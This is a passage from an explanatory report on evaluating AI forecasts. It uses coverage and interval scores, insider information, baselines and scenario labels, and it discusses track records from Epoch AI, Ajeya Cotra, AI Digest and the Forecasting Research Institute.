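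This is evidence that past trends help to predict model counts, but it covers only the accuracy of single-number forecasts. Epoch AI did not report how often its 80% intervals would have contained the outcomes. An error of 5 models would fall within a range of plus or minus 10 but outside a range of plus or minus 2, which would be overconfident.

The average error is also hard to interpret without the counts. An error of 5 would be small for a threshold that 50 new models passed and large for one that only 8 passed. Both tests use predictions for 2024, so an unusual year or still-incomplete records would affect both results.

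Epoch AI backtested a simpler method than the one it used for its forecasts. It extrapolated the average trend in training compute directly, without deriving the trend from investment and the distribution of compute among models. The results therefore provide little evidence about the conservative and aggressive scenarios, which depend on different assumptions about investment.

To test coverage, Epoch AI would have to calculate its intervals using only data from before a cut-off date, then check them against later counts. It could repeat this for every cut-off from 2015 onwards, but the forecast periods would overlap, so a single boom would appear in several of them.

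### How many outcomes a coverage test needs

Suppose a scorer wants to know whether a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time or only 75%. The scorer sets a maximum number of misses, and the forecaster passes by staying within it. The table shows how often this test gives the wrong answer when outcomes are independent.

| Number of ranges | Most misses allowed | Forecaster with 90% coverage fails | Forecaster with 75% coverage passes |
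|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 24% |
| 20 | 3 | 13% | 23% |
| 40 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 11 | 4% | 4% |

With 10 ranges, the scorer is wrong about a quarter of the time. It takes about 40 ranges to bring both error rates down to 10%, and about 70 to get them below 5%. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 90% against 85%, takes far more.

Showing that ranges are too wide also takes many outcomes. Even if every 90% range contains its outcome, the scorer needs 29 independent outcomes before well-calibrated ranges would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same.

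Forecasts about AI rarely provide many independent tests of coverage, because many of them depend on investment. An investment boom would increase chip sales, the cost of the largest training run and the number of models above every threshold. Suppose a forecaster publishes 24 ranges that would all miss the outcome in a boom and all contain it otherwise, and the chance of a boom is 10%. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, but the forecaster's record will show either 100% or 0% coverage, not 90%.

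In practice the link is weaker. If the correlation between any two hits is r, then n ranges give about as precise an estimate of coverage as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 24 ranges provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, and even 1,000 would provide only as much as 3.3. Three independent ranges with a true coverage of 75% would all contain their outcomes 42% of the time, so a perfect record on 24 correlated ranges would be only weak evidence against overconfidence. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kumar and Manning's counts, but they overlap so much that it could easily be higher than 0.3.

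This also weakens the earlier argument that their ranges are too wide. The 8% chance of a perfect record assumes 24 independent outcomes. If the counts are equivalent to only three independent outcomes, calibrated ranges would all contain their outcomes 73% of the time. So the test can't show whether the ranges are too wide, too narrow or about right.

A forecaster can build a more informative record by answering questions whose outcomes don't depend on the same cause. Counts of new models in separate years are better for this than cumulative counts, and questions about other fields are better still. But questions about other fields mainly test the forecaster's general judgement, and a simulation built only to count models can't produce forecasts for them.

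### Ranges that are right only on average

Coverage over a whole record can hide errors that cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example by Hamill in which a chief forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred half a standard deviation too high, another's are centred half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are 1.3 times as wide as they should be. Their 90% ranges contain the outcome 86%, 86% and 97% of the time, an average of 89%. The chief forecaster therefore looks well calibrated, even though every forecast is off-centre or too wide.

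Conditional calibration means having the right coverage within each relevant group of forecasts. For AI forecasts, the groups could be short and long horizons, or thresholds near the largest models and far below them. Suppose a forecaster gives equal numbers of one-year and four-year ranges, all meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. If the one-year ranges always contain it and the four-year ranges contain it 80% of the time, overall coverage is 90%, but a regulator planning for the next four years would be relying on the four-year ranges, which are overconfident.

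The strictest version of calibration groups forecasts by their exact range. When a forecaster gives a 90% range of 12 to 38, the outcome should be below 12 in 5% of cases and above 38 in another 5%. Nobody can check this directly, because a forecaster may give that exact range only once.

Allen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that higher ranges tend to go with higher outcomes. They count one range as higher than another if both of its bounds are at least as high. They then use isotonic distributional regression to estimate from the outcomes what the bounds should have been, while keeping the ranges in the same order. The difference between the corrected and original ranges shows how miscalibrated the forecaster was.

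They use this to split the average interval score into three parts:

Average interval score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

- Uncertainty is the score from giving the same range every time, with the bounds set at the best quantiles for all the outcomes together. It measures how hard the questions were.
- Discrimination is the improvement from that constant range to the corrected ranges. It measures how well the forecaster could tell high outcomes from low ones.
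- Miscalibration is how much worse the original ranges scored than the corrected ones.

For example, suppose outcomes follow the bell curves from their simulation, and a forecaster knows the centre each time but gives ranges half as wide as they should be. With unlimited data, uncertainty would be 5.83, discrimination 1.71 and miscalibration 2.14, for an average score of about 6.3. The ranges would contain only 59% of the outcomes. This forecaster would score worse than someone who gives the same range every time, but the decomposition shows that the problem is easy to fix, because doubling the width would remove the miscalibration and leave a score of about 4.1.

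In real data, the method also finds problems that a coverage check misses. Allen and colleagues applied it to eight prediction methods on three datasets: school test results, bicycle rentals and comments on Facebook posts. All eight had roughly the right coverage on every dataset, but none was fully calibrated by the stricter standard. On the school data, most methods lost more through miscalibration than they gained through discrimination, so giving the same range for every case would have scored better.

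The decomposition usually needs the equivalent of at least 500 independent outcomes. The school dataset, with 433 test cases, was slightly short of that, and published AI forecasts provide far fewer. The decomposition also works poorly when many ranges lie inside one another, because neither range in a nested pair counts as higher. For now, a scorer can list hits and misses separately for each horizon and threshold, along with the direction of each miss. If every four-year forecast from several unrelated groups missed on the same side, that would be worth knowing even without a reliable coverage figure.

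## What makes a forecast ambitious or conservative

People often call a forecast ambitious or conservative long before they know the outcome. The words can refer to any of four things:

- how far the forecast is from an extrapolation of the recent trend
- how far it is from what other forecasters expect
- how far a number is from the forecaster's own median, as when someone presents their 90% quantile as an "aggressive" case
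- how narrow the range is, because a narrow range claims more precision

In the first three senses, an ambitious AI forecast usually predicts more computing power or faster progress. In the fourth, a very narrow range is ambitious whether it is around a high or a low number.

The same number can be ambitious by one comparison and conservative by another. Dean forecast growth of 2.25 times a year in the world's AI chips. That was well above the 1.8 that suppliers' plans implied, but far below the 4.1 that Kumar and Manning assumed that same month for AI computing power.

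### From ambitious to conservative in two months

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. One was about the 50% time horizon on software tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The longest at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40 hours.

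Her median of 24 hours was ambitious compared with the long-run trend. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two more doublings would give about 19 hours. But METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, three doublings in a year would give 39 hours, which makes her median look conservative.

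Several other forecasters told Cotra that her January predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. Some, including people who generally expected faster progress than she did, also thought her 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year was a bit high.

In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she felt her software forecasts were "much too conservative". METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that the year-end time horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

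Whether a forecast is ambitious or conservative also depends on which tasks it covers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on work inside the company to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. He and Cotra could both be right, because METR's software tasks are easier to specify and check than everyday research. A forecast of 24 hours could therefore be too low for METR's tasks but too high for everyday research.

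### What a forecaster knows

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours looked different in March because she knew more by then. A forecaster's information set is everything they know when they make the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, define the ideal forecast as the distribution of the outcome given that information. Under a proper scoring rule, no other forecast based on the same information has a better expected score.

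They also prove that more information never makes the expected score of an ideal forecast worse. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the expected score improves unless the extra information leaves the forecast distribution unchanged. The result doesn't apply to forecasters who misread what they know, so an insider can still score worse than an outsider.

Two forecasters can give very different answers and both be calibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a prediction is calibrated exactly when it is the expected value of the outcome given some information set. That set may be small, so someone who knows only how often it rains in April can make calibrated forecasts for the month by giving that frequency as the probability of rain every day.

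Checking coverage therefore doesn't show who knew more. Holzmann and Eulert show that average scores can, for example when banks estimate their possible losses.

Extra information sometimes changes the distribution but not the median. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a coin flip decides whether the next year will be calm or turbulent, and the median outcome is the same either way. A forecaster who knows how the coin landed gives the same median as one who doesn't, so their medians get the same score. Their full distributions score differently because the first forecaster knows how wide to make the distribution.

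More information usually narrows a forecast. According to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), a calibrated forecast based on more information is at least as sharp on average as one based on less. But sharpness here measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, and a 90% range can widen with more information.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that developers have trained one, two or three models above some very high threshold, with each number equally likely, and a 96% chance that they have trained none. An outsider's 90% range is 0 to 0. An insider who knows whether any such models exist gives a range of 0 to 0 if there are none and 1 to 3 if there are some. The insider's ranges are wider on average, but the insider's expected interval score is 0.08, compared with 1.6 for the outsider.

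### An outsider and an insider

Suppose an outsider forecasts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast has a median of 24 and follows a bell curve in the base-10 logarithm of the count, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An insider knows everything the outsider knows and has also seen several developers' training plans, so the insider's forecast has a smaller standard deviation of 0.09.

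If both forecasters are calibrated, the insider's median must vary with the plans. The outsider's variance equals the insider's variance plus the variance of the insider's median, and 0.15² = 0.09² + 0.12², so the insider's median varies around 24 with a standard deviation of 0.12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.3. An insider who narrowed the range this much but always kept the median at 24 would be overconfident.

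In this case, the plans lead the insider to a median of 36. The logarithm of 36/24 is 0.176, or 1.17 of the outsider's standard deviations, which puts 36 at the outsider's 88th percentile.

| | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24 | 36 |
| 90% range | 14 to 42 | 26 to 51 |
| Position of the other forecaster's median | 88th percentile | 2.5th percentile |
| Average interval score over many such questions (logarithmic; lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.37 |

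The insider's forecast looks ambitious to the outsider because it is both high and narrow. The insider sees only a 2.5% chance that the count will be as low as the outsider's median, so that median looks very conservative to the insider, though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

An insider might compromise to avoid looking extreme. Centring their range on 30 and keeping its logarithmic width would raise their expected score for this question from 0.37 to 0.53. Copying the outsider's range would raise it to 0.72.

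A forecaster can also be far from all the others without having made a mistake. Suppose a second insider has separate evidence that is just as informative and also arrives at 36. If the errors in the two sets of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would have a median of about 39, higher than either insider's. Each insider moved only part of the way from 24 toward the value their own evidence suggested, because that evidence might be wrong, and their agreement makes that less likely.

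### Unreleased results

Staff at AI companies see results months before the public does. On 13 December 2024, Cotra registered forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best score had been about 2%. An OpenAI employee who forecast at least 24% in mid-December would have looked extremely bold to outsiders, but would only have been repeating a result the company already had.

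Cotra overestimated progress on almost every other benchmark in that set, so someone who saw only her FrontierMath forecast would wrongly conclude that her benchmark forecasts that year were generally too conservative.

Sometimes outsiders know that inside information exists but can't check it. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People who have read the full version can judge how strong the evidence is and adjust their forecasts, while everyone else has to decide how far to trust the reported doubling.

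Inside knowledge is also hard to separate from optimism in a company's forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Anthropic was the only AI company it knew of with an official forecast of this kind. Anthropic may have based its forecast on unreleased results, but a company that raises money on the promise of AI also benefits if people expect rapid progress.

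A scorer can't see what forecasters knew, but can ask whether they work for a company whose results affect the question. Reporting insiders' scores separately then shows how much their access helped. In a single ranking, outsiders could look like poor forecasters simply because they had less information.

### Forecasts made close to the outcome

A forecaster who waits has an advantage similar to an insider's. If monthly errors in growth are independent, the standard deviation of a forecast is proportional to the square root of the time remaining, so a standard deviation of 0.15 a year ahead becomes 0.075 three months ahead. With a median of 24, the 90% range narrows from between 14 and 42 to between 18 and 32, and the expected logarithmic interval score halves.

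The late forecast has a much narrower range, but it is no more ambitious in any useful sense. To compare the two forecasters' skill, a scorer has to use forecasts made on the same date or compare each forecast with a baseline from its own date.

The trend's starting point also changes each time a new model comes out. In January, two doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 gave 19 hours for the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours with ten months left, the same growth rate gives 38 hours. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours therefore went from above the trend to below it.

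The new starting point is also uncertain. Starting from 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the calculation gives only 17 hours, so 24 hours would still be above the trend. Cotra's revision relied partly on the individual tasks the model had solved, which an extrapolation from the 12-hour estimate doesn't take into account.

### How Epoch AI chose its scenario labels

To set the "conservative", "median" and "aggressive" scenarios in its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI started with historical trends and considered how they might change, given the likely limits on computing power and the clusters that developers had announced. The conservative scenario drew on clusters that were already under construction and cost around $10 billion each.

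On 24 March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members gave medians and 10% and 90% quantiles for two of the inputs: investment in the largest training run in 2028, and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. Epoch AI reports that its scenarios roughly agreed with the average staff forecast. This is a useful check for mistakes, but because the staff share data and assumptions, it doesn't show how the scenarios compare with outside opinion.

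Epoch AI then added up the electricity needed to train all the models in each scenario. The median and aggressive scenarios needed too much electricity, so it lowered the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have around 100 gigawatts by then. The highest estimate it found, in a RAND report, was also about 700. Epoch AI considers the scenario plausible but unlikely. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts.

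These cuts make the labels misleading about how far each forecast is from the trend. At the past rate of about threefold a year, the cost of the largest cluster would rise from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $729 billion five years later.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | Compared with the start of 2025 | Compared with the threefold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 times | 0.04 times |
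| Median | $200 billion | 67 times | 0.27 times |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 333 times | 1.4 times |

The aggressive scenario for investment is closer to the trend than the median scenario is. The conservative scenario is far below the trend, but even there the cost of the largest cluster grows tenfold. Epoch AI assumed that investment would level off instead of falling, because training compute had grown for 15 years and companies had already planned so much construction.

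One input to the aggressive scenario is based on a probability. Epoch AI assumed that 18% of notable models would be near the largest run, mainly to match a July 2024 staff forecast whose average 90% quantile was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. But matching one input to an older forecast for a single date doesn't give the whole scenario a 10% chance of being exceeded.

Other forecasters would apply these labels to different counts. The conservative and aggressive counts for the end of 2026, about 10 and 80, are both outside Kumar and Manning's 90% range of 12 to 38. Even Epoch AI's median of about 30 would be at roughly the 75th to 80th percentile of Kumar and Manning's forecast.

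### Tasks with an 80% or 20% chance

Cotra avoided some of this ambiguity by stating probabilities. In January 2026, she chose one "low-end" and one "high-end" task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each low-end task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each high-end task. "Low" and "high" therefore refer to her own distribution. If her probabilities were right, she could expect AI to achieve about four of the low-end tasks and one of the high-end ones.

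She reviewed all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with this status as of 13 August:

| Area | Low-end task (80%) | Status | High-end task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
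| Video | Make a fairly coherent 4-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably achieved | Make a ten-hour text game or a visual novel of high quality | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

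The clearest result was in mathematics, where several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Agents could play Slay the Spire on their own, but in one project that used software built for the game, they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher difficulty.

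The high-end mathematics task was harder to judge. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems, and formal proof-checking software had verified the solutions. But several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain such results well enough to write the paper without help. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and felt that AI had achieved the task "in spirit".

Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Forecasts that had seemed too ambitious to some of her peers in January looked too conservative to her in August. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. She also left much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which disagreed about the party.

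Underestimating the pace doesn't necessarily lead to a bad score. Suppose the August statuses were final, with the visual novel counted as achieved and the paper not. Cotra's average Brier score would be 0.16, which is what a forecaster should expect when 80% and 20% probabilities are right. If AI also managed the party and the short video by December, her score would improve to 0.04, even though progress would have been faster. Counting the paper as achieved would worsen either score by 0.06.

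The ten tasks also don't cover their areas evenly. Cotra later thought her two video tasks were too similar, because most of the difficulty of a ten-minute film may lie in making a coherent four-minute scene. She had given the short video a probability of 80% and the film 20%, which implied about a 60% chance that AI would manage the short video but not the film. That estimate was too high if one breakthrough would make both possible.

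### Skill depends on the baseline

*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines a forecaster's skill relative to a baseline in terms of expected scores, where lower is better:

Skill = (baseline's score − forecaster's score) / baseline's score

A forecaster who halves the baseline's score has a skill of 0.5, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill. The maximum is 1, which forecasters usually can't reach because outcomes are partly unpredictable. The formula doesn't work for logarithmic scores, which can be negative or zero and so have no natural starting point for measuring a percentage improvement.

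Dividing by the baseline's expected score doesn't change who ranks first, as long as everyone has the same baseline. In practice, scorers divide by the baseline's average score on actual outcomes. The denominator then depends on those outcomes, which can make skill scores improper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn.

The table compares Cotra's median of 24 hours with several baselines, using a hypothetical time horizon of 50 hours at the end of 2026. Each forecast's score is its distance from that outcome in base-10 logarithms.

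| Baseline | Baseline forecast | Cotra's median compared with it | Skill if the outcome is 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 hours | 5 times as high | 0.69 |
| Two doublings a year | 19 hours | 1.2 times as high | 0.23 |
| Three doublings a year | 39 hours | 0.6 times as high | −1.8 |

The same median looks ambitious and skilful against the first baseline but conservative and unskilful against the last. If the outcome were 15 hours, the order would change, and the forecaster's skill would be 0.5 against three doublings and −0.9 against two.

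*The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) compares a random weather forecast with persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue, and finds persistence harder to beat. For AI compute and time horizons, "no change" is usually very easy to beat because these quantities grow so quickly. Assuming that the growth rate will continue is closer to what persistence means for the weather.

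Epidemic forecasters also have to choose a baseline. *Mind the Baseline* evaluated ten kinds of baseline model with data from the COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs and found that the choice greatly affected the results. A peer score uses the other forecasters as the baseline, so someone who beats every simple trend can still get a negative score in a strong group.

A scorer should specify the baseline, including the period used to fit the trend, before the outcome is known. For time horizons, "the recent trend" could mean either of the last two rows of the table. Reporting skill against both is better than choosing one, because it shows whether the forecaster did more than pick the right growth rate.

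### Whether a conservative forecast is the safe one

Whether a low forecast is safer than a high one depends on what the user loses if the number is wrong. Forecasters sometimes give low numbers because they seem safer, but a regulator that prepares for too few models may not be able to check the ones that arrive.

Suppose each model beyond an agency's plan costs it 3 units in missed or delayed checks, and each place in the plan that no model fills costs 1 unit in unused staff time. By the same reasoning as for the bounds of a prediction interval, the agency should plan for the quantile given by:

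Cost of planning too low / (cost of planning too low + cost of planning too high)

Here that is 3/(3 + 1), or the 75% quantile, which is about 30 models for the outsider with a median of 24. If unused staff time cost three times as much as missed checks, the agency should plan for the 25% quantile, or 19 models. The table shows the expected cost of three plans.

| Models planned for | Expected cost if planning too low costs 3 and too high costs 1 | Expected cost if planning too low costs 1 and too high costs 3 |
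|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 10 |
| 24 | 15 | 12 |
| 30 | 12 | 21 |

The low plan costs twice as much as the high one in the first case and is the safe choice only in the second. These costs are invented, and an agency would need to estimate its own, but even a rough idea of which error is worse is enough to decide whether to plan above or below the median.

Banks use "conservative" in nearly the opposite way. A conservative estimate of possible losses is a high one, because a bank that expects small losses may keep too little money in reserve. Holzmann and Eulert study loss estimates that are typically the 99% or 99.9% quantile. A regulator that worries most about missing dangerous models should use the word as banks do and plan for a high count.

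A company that builds chip factories may face the reverse problem, since unused factories are expensive. This could be one reason the suppliers in Dean's forecast planned less growth than they delivered. A plan that is sensible for a supplier can still be a poor median forecast, because it also reflects the cost of building too much.

The forecaster should therefore leave the safety margin to the user. If a forecaster lowers the median to be cautious, a regulator can't recover the forecaster's actual estimate and may plan for too few models. Raising the median to protect the regulator may lead a chip supplier who reads the same forecast to build too much. If the forecaster reports quantiles without adjusting them, each user can choose a quantile based on how much harm it would face from planning too low or too high.

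## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and they expected faster progress than most people do. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

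### Medians and outcomes in the AI Digest survey

Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark:

- RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's solution
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub
- Cybench: 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions
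- OSWorld: about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath: several hundred very hard mathematics problems

Two more questions covered revenue and public opinion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing it |
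|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

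In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), each median forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians. On benchmarks, these medians were mostly close to the actual results. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

On the log-odds scale, the SWE-bench error is 0.24, about the same as the 0.25 for OSWorld, where the median was almost 13 points too low. The Cybench error is 0.45.

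The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The early group expected roughly 10% and the late group roughly 50%, and the combined median happened to be 40%.

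Outdated starting points explain part of the error in the Cybench and revenue forecasts. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that to 45% instead of 35% gives 72%, which halves the error.

AI Digest's survey put the three companies' annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that their revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion when starting from $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so the forecast would still have been too low, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

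Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year, which for a fast-growing company is lower than annualised revenue in December. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year's total.

Respondents also tried to predict what companies would publish. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies were competing for the top score. But all the models Epoch AI had tested on it had together solved only 87% of the problems, so 88% was a high score to expect from one model.

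The RE-Bench outcome is less certain than the others. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could have done better if someone had tested them, in which case the median forecast was too low.

### Probabilities for OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, which are low, medium, high and critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would reach medium, 65% that model autonomy would reach medium, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would reach high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

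The Brier scores for these medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The third question accounts for most of that average, but in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare it ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced the rating system named in the question. Without that question, the average falls to 0.14, which is much better than guessing. With so few questions, the decision about this one determines whether the forecasters look skilled.

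### Coverage with only seven outcomes

For most questions, Epoch AI compares only medians with outcomes, but it also reports in an appendix how often ranges contained the outcome. A little over a third of respondents gave 80% ranges. Of these 906 ranges, 77% contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%.

That doesn't show the respondents were well calibrated, because the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes. Likewise, 58% coverage on revenue shows that many people misjudged the same outcome, but it doesn't prove they were overconfident.

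Respondents who chose to give ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Epoch AI's appendix doesn't give the widths of the ranges, which are needed to calculate an interval score.

AI Digest ranked respondents individually, with scores from about −6 to 2. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.01 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.06. The difference isn't statistically significant, so accuracy on these short-term questions gave little reason to trust one group's view of the 2030s over the other's.

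Timing also affected the ranking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the survey, judged the outcomes and chose the scoring method, so he left himself off the leaderboard.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records. Its members have tended to expect slower progress than AI Digest's respondents did.

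In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, more than twice the median forecast, and AI reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

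The jump is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one each, and four of them together had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model gets lucky rises with the number tested. But the question asked for the best score, so a lucky result still counts.

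In April and May 2026, the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because AI has to succeed four times out of five. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Unless METR revises that figure, the public's median is already too low, and the other two medians are only slightly above that result.

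The experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 was a reasonable extrapolation when the survey opened. Reaching it from 1.5 hours requires doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than the long-run trend. Extrapolating from Mythos at the same rate gives about 7 hours, twice the experts' median.

Their longer-term forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At the long-run rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

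For both benchmarks, the institute compared results only with the median forecasts, and it is not unusual for an outcome to exceed the median. A scorer would need the experts' upper quantiles for 2026 to tell whether 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro should have surprised the panel. The panel's views varied widely, since a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### An earlier tournament

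The Forecasting Research Institute had seen the same pattern in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. Language models did much better than expected on the benchmarks in three of these questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

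Here the institute went beyond medians and reported how much probability each group had given to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these figures:

| Benchmark | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each of the three outcomes between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 17, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. Across all 38 questions, which also covered other subjects, the two groups did about equally well.

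### Measuring progress against a scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story with dates and numbers but no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score or an interval score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead uses 15 quantitative predictions to measure the "pace of progress", which is how fast AI is progressing relative to the story's timeline. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

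The project's calculations are in a spreadsheet that accompanies the post. The simplest version of the idea is:

Pace multiplier = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

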